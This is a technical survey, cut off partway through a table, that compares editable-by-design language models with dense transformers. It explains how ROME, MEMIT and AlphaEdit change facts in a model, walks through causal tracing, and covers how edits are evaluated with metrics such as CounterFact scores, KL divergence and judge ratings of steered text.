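# Editing language models built to be edited, compared with editing dense transformers

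## What an edit to a language model is, and how it is judged

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Training adjusts its internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to fit a large body of writing. The model acquires grammar and general knowledge this way, but also faults such as outdated facts, stereotypes about professions and abusive language. An edit is a targeted change to one such behaviour, and any other change that comes with it is a side effect.

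An editable-by-design model is trained to contain a component whose parts a person can read and change. A dense transformer is an ordinary transformer language model trained without that constraint, so anyone who wants to edit it must find a suitable place to do so after training.

### From tokens to logits

A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and starts with one vector, a list of numbers, for each. The list is 768 numbers long in a typical model of about 100 million parameters and 4,096 in one of 8 billion. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. The vector that the model computes at one layer for one token is an activation. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the activation at layer $l$ and token position $i$ as a sum:

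$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The term $a$ comes from attention, the part of a layer that carries information between positions. In "The Space Needle is located in the city of", attention lets the final "of" draw on what earlier layers computed at "Needle". It takes a weighted sum over the current and earlier tokens, with weights that the model works out afresh for each text. The term $m$ comes from the feed-forward layer, which handles each position separately:

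$$m_i^{(l)} = W_{proj}\,\sigma\big(W_{fc}\,\gamma(a_i^{(l)} + h_i^{(l-1)})\big)$$

Here $\gamma$ rescales the input, the matrix $W_{fc}$ expands it into a longer list of values (the neurons), $\sigma$ is a non-linear function that cuts off or shrinks negative values, and $W_{proj}$ turns the result back into a vector of the original length. ROME, a method for editing single facts, changes $W_{proj}$ at one layer.

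Since every layer adds its output to what it received, a running sum passes through the whole network. Researchers call it the residual stream. After the last layer the model compares the final activation $h$ with one stored vector $W_y$ for each vocabulary item $y$. The result is a score, the logit $\ell_y = h^\top W_y$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(y) = \frac{e^{\ell_y}}{\sum_{w} e^{\ell_w}}$$

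To write text, the model draws a token from this distribution, appends it and repeats the computation.

The effect of an intervention depends heavily on where in this chain it is made. Adding a vector $v$ to the final activation, just before the comparison with the vocabulary, adds $v^\top W_y$ to the logit of each word $y$, regardless of the context. If the same vector is added at a middle layer, it passes through all the later attention and feed-forward layers, so its effect on the logits depends on the context.

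Training minimises the loss, the average negative log-probability of the token that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Loss calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A loss of 3.0 nats means the model gave the correct next tokens a geometric mean probability of about 5%.

### Building in a part, or finding one afterwards

The case for building in an editable part is that the effects of editing a dense transformer depend on context. In *Backpack Language Models*, Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) argue that almost any intervention on a transformer has complex, non-linear effects, because each activation is a function of the entire preceding text. Their Backpack computes its prediction as a weighted sum of fixed sense vectors, several for each vocabulary item. Changing a sense vector therefore shifts the logits in the same direction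 wherever the word occurs, and only the size of the shift varies. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) add that a direction extracted from a finished model is an estimate that varies with the extraction procedure, whereas the concept vectors in their Steerling-8B are parameters the model uses to predict.

Meng and colleagues traced factual predictions through the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL and found that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network had an outsized effect on the answer at the last token of the subject's name. They concluded that facts correspond to localised computations that can be edited directly. If the behaviours of dense transformers are localised in this way, there is less reason to build a special architecture for editing. Facts, gender biases and topics could well differ in how localised they are.

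Some methods fall between the two approaches. Backpacks and Steerling-8B need training from scratch, while ROME, its many-fact successor MEMIT and steering vectors leave the dense transformer's architecture unchanged. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) take a trained transformer, insert a bottleneck that replaces activations with sums of a few vectors from a fixed list (the codes), and finetune the model, or continue training it. They chose finetuning because it costs less than training from scratch. Concept-bottleneck language models (CB-LLMs) also begin as dense models and gain concept neurons, units that training ties to named concepts, through finetuning.

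| Model or method | Where the editable part comes from | What the editor changes | How long the edit lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | Training from scratch | Sense vectors or their weights | Permanently or during generation |
| Steerling-8B | Training from scratch with concept labels | Strength of a concept's own direction | During generation |
| Codebook models | Finetuning of a dense model | Which codes are active | During generation |
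| CB-LLMs | Finetuning of a dense model | Values of concept neurons | During generation |
| ROME, MEMIT | Analysis of a finished dense model | Feed-forward weights | Permanently |
| Steering vectors | Activations of a finished dense model | Activations | During generation |

The last column cuts across the others. A permanent edit alters the weights. It travels with the model's file, affects every later use and needs no extra machinery when the model runs. An intervention during generation leaves the weights untouched. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, describe it as an in-place change to activations while the model computes its answer. The simplest kind is

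$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha w$$

where $w$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ its strength. Whoever runs the model can turn $\alpha$ up, down or off between two requests, but must have access to the activations in order to do so.

How researchers test an edit depends on what the edit is meant to do. They usually check a corrected fact by looking at the probabilities the model gives to particular words. A push towards a topic shows only in the text the model goes on to write, so a person or a program has to rate that text.

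### Measuring a changed fact

Meng and colleagues built a dataset called CounterFact, with 21,919 records, to test edits to facts. Each record has a subject, a relation, the true object $o^c$ and a false object $o^*$: the Space Needle, its location, Seattle, and Paris, say. The false objects are deliberate. The unedited model gives them low scores, so an edit cannot succeed on the strength of what the model knew already. Three percentages describe the result:

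- The efficacy score is the share of edited prompts on which $P(o^*) > P(o^c)$ after the edit.
- The paraphrase score applies the same comparison to rewordings of the prompt, and so measures generalisation.
- The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts about nearby subjects, such as other sights in Seattle, on which $P(o^c) > P(o^*)$ still holds. It measures specificity.

This standard for success is low. A model that gives Paris 2% and Seattle 1% meets it, although it will nearly always write something else. On zsRE, an older question-answering dataset that Meng and colleagues also used, the new object has to be the model's top choice. *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sets a threshold for each task: at least 20% of the probability on a country's capital, at most 0.1% on a stereotyped attribute, and probabilities for "he" and "she" after a profession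 within a factor of 1.5 of each other. Success rates under these three standards are not comparable.

To combine their percentages, Meng and colleagues take the harmonic mean, which a single low value drags down:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{ES} + \frac{1}{PS} + \frac{1}{NS}}$$

Results for plain finetuning on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J show why the three scores are combined with a harmonic mean. Finetuning on the new statement gave an efficacy score of 100% and a paraphrase score of 96.6%, but the neighbourhood score fell to 10.3%, from 83.0% in the unedited model. The finetuned model rated the new answer as more likely for almost all the neighbouring prompts too. An ordinary average of the three scores would be 69%, while the harmonic mean is 25.5%, hardly better than the unedited model's 23.6%. A version of finetuning that limits how far each weight may move had the opposite problem, scoring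 78.6% on neighbours but only 47.9% on paraphrases.

The score depends as much on the choice of test prompts as on the formula. On zsRE, where the control questions concern unrelated facts, GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of them correctly before editing and 23.2% after finetuning, so finetuning seemed to do little damage. On CounterFact, finetuning the same model cut the neighbourhood score from 78.1% to 40.4%. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to edits being most likely to change answers about related subjects, which a random sample of facts rarely includes.

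Hard negatives are texts that resemble the edited case but on which the model should keep its old behaviour. For an edit about a country's capital, Hewitt and colleagues use paragraphs that mention the country and whose correct continuation is one of its other cities. For an edit to pronoun bias, they use passages in which a pronoun already refers to the person, so the model should stay consistent with that pronoun. They report the average of $-\log p(y \mid x)$ for the correct continuation $y$, where lower is better. They set no pass mark because it is unclear how much change on such texts is tolerable.

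### Measuring damage elsewhere

For text in general, the same authors cap the loss. Let $L_0$ be the original model's loss on a general corpus and $L_{edit}$ the edited model's loss on the same corpus. The degradation bound requires

$$\frac{L_{edit}}{L_0} \le 1 + \epsilon$$

and the values they use for $\epsilon$ are 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001. The bound is a ratio because a given rise in loss means more for a model that starts from a lower one. Take a model with a loss of 3.0 nats and $\epsilon = 0.0001$. The edited model may reach $3.0 \times 1.0001 = 3.0003$, a rise of 0.0003 nats per token. This is a very strict limit on average damage.

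The bound is less strict about damage concentrated in one place. If the entire 0.0003 nats falls on one token in every 10,000, the loss at that token can rise by 3 nats, which lowers the probability of the right word by a factor of 20. An edit that ruins everything the model knows about one rarely mentioned town would pass. The bound and the hard negatives cover different risks, so an evaluation needs both.

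A finer instrument is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two models' whole distributions over the next token:

$$D_{KL}(p_{edit}\,\|\,p_0) = \sum_{w} p_{edit}(w)\,\log\frac{p_{edit}(w)}{p_0(w)}$$

The KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions is zero only where the distributions are identical, so measuring it on tokens unrelated to the edit reveals changes that cancel out in the average loss. Suppose a model chooses between two words, and an edit lowers the correct word's probability from 0.5 to 0.25 in one sentence and raises it from 0.25 to 0.5 in another. The average loss stays the same, but the average divergence is about 0.14 nats. Some editing methods also use the divergence to limit unwanted changes. Hewitt and colleagues add it, measured on general text, to the training objective for their finetuning methods, and ROME includes a KL term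 on the prompt "[subject] is a" to preserve the model's general representation of the subject.

When the model writes freely, there is no given next token to score. A common substitute is perplexity under another model. One feeds the generated text to an independent model $q$ and computes

$$PPL = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

A low perplexity means that $q$ assigned the text a high probability. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) notes that perplexity measures how likely a text is under one particular distribution, not whether it makes sense or is useful. A phrase repeated over and over can score well because it is easy to predict. The exponential also makes averages sensitive to outliers, and in that paper's data an average increase on one dataset came mainly from an outlier in a single model. Meng and colleagues use a separate measure to detect repetition,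 based on how varied a text's two- and three-word sequences are. Plain finetuning scored 100% on efficacy, but it lowered GPT-J's score on this measure from 621.8 to 387.8, which means the model had also become more repetitive.

### Rating steered text

For steering, the usual practice is to have a second language model act as judge. In AxBench the judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporates the concept, 0, 1 or 2 for how well it relates to the instruction, and the same for fluency. Wu and colleagues then take the harmonic mean of the three. Other evaluations fold everything except the concept into one quality score:

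$$H = \frac{2}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{quality}}}$$

with $H$ set to zero if either score is zero, as *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) specifies for its concept and fluency scores.

Madsen and colleagues applied the two-score version to a late pretraining checkpoint of Steerling-8B, over 72 randomly chosen concepts. Steering through the model's own concept vectors gave an average concept score of 1.072 and an average quality of 0.972, so

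$$H = \frac{2 \times 1.072 \times 0.972}{1.072 + 0.972} = 1.020$$

Putting the concept's name and description into the prompt gave a lower concept score than steering, 0.908, but much better text, with a quality score of 1.588. Its harmonic mean was 1.156, which was higher than steering's. With no steering, quality was 1.108 and the concept score was 0.033. The ordinary average for that condition would be 0.57, while the harmonic mean is 0.065.

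The order of averaging also matters. The figure of 1.020 comes from averaging each score over all texts and then taking the harmonic mean of the two averages. Taking the harmonic mean for each text first and then averaging gives 0.843 for the same checkpoint. If half of a method's outputs are on topic but unreadable (2 and 0) and the other half are fluent but off topic (0 and 2), every output is a failure. The first method still gives 1, because both averages are 1, while the second gives 0.

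When an edited model scores high on the target concept but writes useless text, the edit is usually too strong. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) tested a steering vector meant to encourage analogies in a Gemma model. At a strength of 2.0, the model wrote "imagine" 37 to 40 times per response, up from 0 to 2, and quality fell to between 1.0 and 1.4 on a scale that starts at 1. A judge that only counted signs of analogy might still have given these responses a high score.

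*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) describes how the AxBench judge prompts were checked against human ratings. Five people each rated 30 steered texts from six methods, and their ratings correlated with one another at 0.57 and with the judge's at 0.58. The judge's ratings therefore match a person's about as well as another person's do, but that agreement is only moderate, and the sample was small. A large gap between two methods over hundreds of texts is probably real, but a gap of a few hundredths is weak evidence. Scores from different papers are not directly comparable, because the judge model, the scale and the prompts all vary.

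### What a fair contest requires

A comparison between an editable-by-design model and a dense transformer should start with models of equal ability. Hewitt and colleagues found that Pythia models (a family of dense transformers) with fewer than a billion parameters did very well on tests of stereotyping and pronoun bias before any edit, and inferred that the models had not yet learned the biases. Someone who compared a small editable model with a large dense one could mistake the small model's failure to learn a bias for successful debiasing.

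In practice, it is hard to find models of equal ability to compare. A 170-million-parameter Backpack and a 124-million-parameter transformer trained on the same text reached almost the same perplexity, 20.1 and 20.2. But the transformer led by 81.9% to 76.3% on a test of English grammar, and the Backpack led by 37.5% to 34.9% on predicting the last word of long passages. The Backpack also had 46 million extra parameters, nearly all in its sense vectors. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. It compares a 412-million-parameter model that has a separate input channel for concepts with an ordinary 399-million-parameter transformer that had the same data and training recipe. The paper's larger model, with 3 billion parameters, was compared with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was trained on more than twenty times as much text. Those two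 models could be steered about equally well and the Qwen model wrote better, but the comparison can't show how much of the difference in quality is due to the architecture.

The methods being compared also need the same information. MEMIT is designed to use a label showing which words name the subject of a fact. When Hewitt and colleagues gave it only the sentence, as they did for its competitors, it raised the success rate on capitals by 2.7 percentage points in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. With the subject marked, the gain was 21.0 points, and the gain on pronoun bias rose from 7.3 to 32.2. Training data can also change the result of a comparison. Steering was stronger in the 3-billion-parameter model of Castillo and colleagues than with four standard methods on a comparable Pythia model. But after they finetuned that Pythia model on their own examples of steered conversation, with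 the concept stated in the prompt, its steering was stronger than their model's. They consider that comparison favourable to Pythia, and their model kept more of its steering effect under adversarial prompts.

Both sides should also be allowed the same amount of damage. For permanent edits, this means using the same $\epsilon$, whose value can change which method wins. In one comparison of three methods on GPT-J, the one that came last at 0.001 came first at 0.00001. For steering, it means either comparing whole curves of concept score against quality, or choosing each method's strength on some prompts and reporting results on others. Wu and colleagues split their ten instructions per concept in half for the second approach. Without such a split, a method whose results are sensitive to strength gains an advantage from having its strength chosen on the test prompts.

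Finally, an editing method has to be compared with strong baselines. Steering methods are often compared with each other, but a user who wants text about a topic can just ask the model for it. On Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, Wu and colleagues found that prompting beat every other way of steering, and that finetuning came second. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large number of rarely active features, were not competitive. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the result on autoencoders, reporting that they can outperform simple baselines. Baselines also have to be tuned. Hewitt and colleagues found all the methods they tried highly sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, so a baseline run at its default settings may lose just because those settings suit it poorly.

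Edits that use the readable parts of a model built to be edited also need to be compared with ordinary finetuning of the same model, which gives those parts no special treatment. This comparison shows whether the readable parts help an editor. Judging whether they were worth building requires the other comparison, with a dense transformer of equal ability edited by the best method available for it.

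## Changing a fact in a dense transformer: ROME and MEMIT

Meng and colleagues built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test a hypothesis about where language models store facts. If the hypothesis is right, rewriting the weights there should change one fact and leave others unchanged. MEMIT, which several of the same researchers published later in 2022, edits thousands of facts at once, and newer editors still build on its weight update.

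### Finding where a model recalls a fact

Causal tracing searches for the activations that carry a fact through the network. It compares three runs of the model on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The experimenter saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model loses information about which building the text concerns and usually gets the answer wrong.
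3. The restored run repeats the corrupted one, noise included, but the experimenter puts back the clean activation at one token and one layer. The rest of the computation continues from there.

If the right answer returns, the restored activation carried information about it. Let $P_*[o]$ be the probability of the correct object $o$ in the corrupted run. The indirect effect of an activation $h$ is the probability that restoring it wins back:

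$$IE(h) = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o] - P_*[o]$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) shows a trace in which noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found that noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected just before the model answers. Restoring only the output of the feed-forward layers at the subject's last token had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

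In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored an activation but held the later feed-forward outputs at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring activations in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring those in higher layers kept most of its effect. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network take in a representation of the subject and add what the model knows about it to the residual stream, and that attention in later layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could hold any fact.

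When experimenters trace feed-forward layers, they restore a run of adjacent layers together, often five or ten. A trace therefore identifies a region of the network, which is less precise than the phrase "where the fact is stored" suggests.

### Keys, values and the rank-one update

ROME edits $W_{proj}$, the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, written $W$ from here on. This matrix takes a list of neuron values $k$ and returns the layer's output $Wk$. Meng and colleagues treat it as a memory in which $k$ is a key that represents the subject and $v = Wk$ is a value that represents what the layer recalls about it. (Attention has its own keys and values, which are unrelated.) Stack all the stored keys as columns of a matrix $K$ and their values as columns of $V$. The matrix that fits these pairs with the least squared error satisfies

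$$WKK^\top = VK^\top$$

ROME assumes that training has left $W$ in this state.

To find the key $k_*$ for a subject $s$, the method runs the subject's name through the model with each of 50 short random openings $x_j$ placed before it, reads the neuron values at the name's last token and averages them. Averaging makes the key less dependent on any one context.

The value $v_*$ comes from gradient descent with the weights held fixed. The method replaces the layer's output $m$ at the subject's last token with a trial vector $z$, and adjusts $z$ to minimise

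$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{m:=z}\big[o^* \mid x_j + p\big] \;+\; D_{KL}\big(P_{m:=z}[x \mid p']\,\|\,P[x \mid p']\big)$$

Here $p$ is the factual prompt, $o^*$ is the new object and $p'$ is the prompt "[subject] is a". The logarithm term favors vectors that make the model predict "Paris" after "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the KL term limits changes to the model's general representation of the subject. $v_*$ need not resemble a value that the layer would normally produce.

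What remains is to find a new matrix $\hat W$ that sends $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$ and disturbs the old pairs as little as possible:

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

With a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ for the constraint, setting the derivative of $\tfrac12\|\hat WK - V\|^2 - \Lambda^\top(\hat Wk_* - v_*)$ to zero gives

$$\hat WKK^\top - VK^\top = \Lambda k_*^\top$$

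Now subtract the equation for the old matrix and write $C = KK^\top$. This leaves $(\hat W - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, and since $C$ is symmetric,

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

Substituting $\hat W$ into the constraint gives $\Lambda$. The correction is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. Nobody can list the keys a model stored during training, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$, the uncentred covariance of the keys, from a sample of Wikipedia text.

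The formula also shows where side effects come from. Any other key $k$ receives a share of the same change:

$$(\hat W - W)k = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

For a memory with two dimensions, let $W$ be the identity matrix, $k_* = (1, 0)$ and $v_* = (0, 2)$, so the edit has to add $(-1, 2)$ to the output for $k_*$. If $C$ is also the identity, an unrelated key $k' = (0.6, 0.8)$ receives 0.6 times this change. Its output moves from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0, 2)$, which equals $v_*$, so the edited model would place the second landmark in Paris too.

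Suppose instead that keys like $k'$ are common, so that $C$ has variance 9 along $k'$ and 1 across it. Then $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_* = 0.36/9 + 0.64 = 0.68$ and $k_*^\top C^{-1}k' = 0.6/9 \approx 0.067$. The share at $k'$ falls to $0.067/0.68$, or about 0.10, and its output becomes roughly $(0.5, 1.0)$, while $k_*$ still receives the whole change. But a key in the rare direction, $(0.8, -0.6)$, now receives 1.18 of the change instead of 0.8, so the covariance moves the damage to keys that seldom occur. Averaged over old keys with this covariance, the squared change drops from 3.88 to 1.47 times the squared length of the edit. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) proves the general result that, for normally distributed keys with mean zero, ROME's update adds the least total variance to the layer's output of all rank-one updates that meet the constraint.

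### Many facts at once

An exact constraint for each of thousands of facts would leave little room for anything else. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, the paper that introduced MEMIT, therefore treat new facts in the same way as old ones, as pairs to fit with small squared error. Let $K_0$ and $V_0$ hold the old keys and values, and $K_1$ and $V_1$ the new ones. The least-squares condition for the new matrix is

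$$(W + \Delta)(K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top) = V_0K_0^\top + V_1K_1^\top$$

Subtracting the condition that the old matrix satisfied, $WK_0K_0^\top = V_0K_0^\top$, and writing $R = V_1 - WK_1$ for the error on the new facts gives

$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,E[kk^\top]$$

The number $\lambda$, typically 15,000, sets the weight of old memories relative to new ones. ROME has no such setting because multiplying $C$ by a constant doesn't change its update. In the two-dimensional example, MEMIT's rule with $C_0$ equal to the uneven covariance delivers only 40% of the change to $k_*$, and 4% to $k'$. A smaller $\lambda$ brings the result closer to ROME's. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the two methods as versions of one objective, to preserve old associations and memorise new ones, where ROME treats memorisation as a strict equality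 and MEMIT treats it as a least-squares term.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, causal tracing pointed to layers 3 to 8. For each fact, gradient descent first finds a target $z$ for the activation at layer 8, at the subject's last token, that makes the model predict the new object. The method then works upwards. At layer $l$ it asks the feed-forward matrix to supply the fraction

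$$r^l = \frac{z - h^{L}}{L - l + 1}, \qquad L = 8$$

of whatever is still missing. That is a sixth of the gap at layer 3, a fifth of the remainder at layer 4, and everything left at layer 8. Because a change in one layer alters the inputs to all the later ones, the procedure recomputes the activations after every step. The reason for spreading the edit is that several small changes to weights tend to do less harm than one large change.

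### The original results

Meng and colleagues first tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with 10,000 zsRE questions, making one edit at a time. The edited model gave the new answer to 99.8% of the questions, and its accuracy on unrelated facts did not change. But ROME had no clear lead on this dataset. Plain finetuning reached 99.6%. MEND, which trains a second neural network to predict weight changes, reached 99.4% after training on zsRE and did better than ROME on reworded questions.

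Across 7,500 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME had an efficacy score of 100%, a paraphrase score of 96.4% and a neighbourhood score of 75.4%, the last less than three points below the unedited model's. The harmonic mean of the three scores was 89.2, compared with 66.9 for the best of seven baselines. The edits were noticeably weaker on reworded prompts, where the new object's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 62.7 percentage points, compared with 97.9 points on the edited prompt.

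One ROME edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL. The edited model wrote that he had collaborated with Joseph Lister, "a fellow physician", and had invented the first vaccine, so the change reached related statements but the model also made up a biography to fit it. The edit did not spread to another physicist, Robert Millikan, whom the model described as an astronomer both before and after. For 50 edits, fifteen volunteers compared ROME's text with text from a finetuning method that limits weight changes. They were 1.8 times as likely to find ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent, a difference that the automatic measure of repetition had not detected.

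ROME edits only one fact at a time, and Meng and colleagues did not intend it for large-scale use. Its edits also work in only one direction. A model that learns a new completion for "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" does not learn the matching completion for "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". MEMIT has the same limit and needs separate edits for "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook".

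The MEMIT paper tested what happens at scale. This table combines its results for 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J with the earlier results for ROME on the same model:

| Method on GPT-J | Edits in the model | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 10,000 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
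| Finetuning with weight decay | 10,000 | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 |
| MEMIT, all edits together | 10,000 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |

ROME worked well up to 10 edits but was declining at 32, and after 10,000 the model's choice between old and new objects was no better than chance. With few edits it generalised better than MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues attribute to ROME's exact constraint. On 10,000 true facts from zsRE, MEMIT raised accuracy from 26.4% to 96.7%, with 89.7% on paraphrases, while accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. It also worked on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, with a harmonic mean of 82.0 on CounterFact. The 10,000 edits took 7.4 hours on GPT-J, compared with 29 minutes for finetuning. MEMIT had the advantage of receiving all the facts in one batch, and it also breaks down when thousands of edits are applied one at a time.

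### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues offered ROME's success as support for causal tracing. They had applied the method at every layer and several token positions of GPT-2 XL, and its edits generalised best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. This was roughly where the average trace had pointed. Hase and colleagues asked whether the match also holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, and found many of them outside layers 4 to 9, the range in which ROME and MEMIT usually edit that model. They then edited each fact at nine different layers. Their rewrite score is the rise in the new object's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise:

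$$\frac{p_{edit}(o^*) - p_0(o^*)}{1 - p_0(o^*)}$$

Edits at layer 6 did not work better for facts with a strong tracing effect at that layer. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 there and close to zero at most other layers. If tracing showed where to edit, the correlation should have been positive. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

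ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects failure at the last layer. But they also found no relationship between tracing results and edit success when they used paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, GPT-2 XL, zsRE or other editing methods. They also tried tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or forcing the model to give the right answer when the subject is noisy. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. They still credit tracing with identifying the subject's last token as the place to edit, and suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers have accumulated.

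*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* explains how an edit could work in a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact. Imagine a network that copies its input $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. The value $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero. Only $h_3$ does any work. Now take the hidden values for $x$ and move them towards those for another input $x'$, but only along the combined direction of $h_1$ and $h_2$. They become

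$$\Big(\frac{x + x'}{2},\ \frac{x' - x}{2},\ x\Big)$$

and the output is $x'$. The intervention changed the answer through a path that the network never uses. Feed-forward layers have plenty of room for this, because their second matrix maps a long list of neurons to a much shorter vector and ignores most directions. The paper shows that ROME edits in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL are approximately equivalent to interventions of this kind. When it removed the part of each intervention that lay in the ignored directions, all the rewrite scores fell below 0.001. ROME edits should therefore exist in many layers, whether or not those layers store the fact.

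This weakens part of the original case for ROME, the inference that a successful edit shows where the model stores a fact, though the edit can still be useful. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) reach a similar conclusion. They searched for the best possible edit at a given location and found that edits at random locations could change behaviour as effectively as training the full model.

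A better way of locating facts might still improve editing. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, confirmed on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B that finetuning only the parts picked out by causal tracing and similar methods was often no better than finetuning the whole model. They then tried editing only the layers where the model first looks up a fact. For athletes and their sports, they chose the layers where a simple classifier's accuracy at reading the sport from the activations rose fastest. These edits were more robust when tested with multiple-choice questions, and the old answers were harder to bring back with further training. The edits used gradient descent, so the result may not apply to ROME's closed-form update.

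Trying several layers on a sample of facts appears to be a better way to pick one than tracing. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for a whole dataset, using a variant of ROME on GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. The single layer was usually almost as good. On WikiBio, the paper's hardest dataset for GPT-2 XL, the single layer gave a rewrite accuracy of 82.6%, compared with 89.0% for a separate choice per fact and 68.9% for the layer chosen by tracing. A layer chosen on one set of facts also worked on others, and Datta and colleagues could estimate a good layer from gradients without making any edits.

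Traces of single facts are also unstable. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), traces for three wordings of the Eiffel Tower's location pointed to layers 16, 12 and 20. Average traces identify the token more reliably than the layer. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) again found the strongest effects at the subject's last token in Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. But in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, average traces matched the best layers for editing almost perfectly in one model (a correlation of 0.98) and poorly in another (0.33). Researchers still choose layers this way, as *Moir* (2026) does for MEMIT. *Moir* also found that instruction tuning moved the peak in Qwen3 from layer 8 to layer 14, so a layer chosen for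 a base model may not suit its chat version.

ROME also works outside transformers. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) applied it to Mamba-2.8b, which has no attention or feed-forward layers. They successfully edited facts in early to middle layers through any of three matrices in each block.

### What newer methods change in the update

Most of the successors keep MEMIT's least-squares equation and change how it protects existing knowledge. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replace the compromise between old and new facts with a projection. They collect keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and look for directions in which these keys have almost no variance. A matrix $P$ projects onto those directions, and the update acts only there. If $PK_0 = 0$ holds exactly, then $(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$, and the edit cannot affect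 any of the old keys. The resulting update is

$$\Delta = RK_1^\top P\,\big(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I\big)^{-1}$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, which the method also protects.

In practice the old keys vary at least a little in every direction, so the exact null space contains only the zero vector. AlphaEdit treats directions with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as empty. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, measured the consequences on LLaMA3-8B. The change to old outputs, $\|(W + \Delta)K_0 - V_0\|$, grew over 2,000 edits and often exceeded MEMIT's. The two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the projection treats the rare direction $(0.8, -0.6)$ as empty, and leave out the regularising term $I$. The rules then divide the edit as follows:

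| Update rule | Share at $k_*$ | Share at common key $k'$ | Share at rare key | Average squared change to old keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME with $C$ set to the identity | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 3.88 |
| ROME with the true covariance | 1 | 0.10 | 1.18 | 1.47 |
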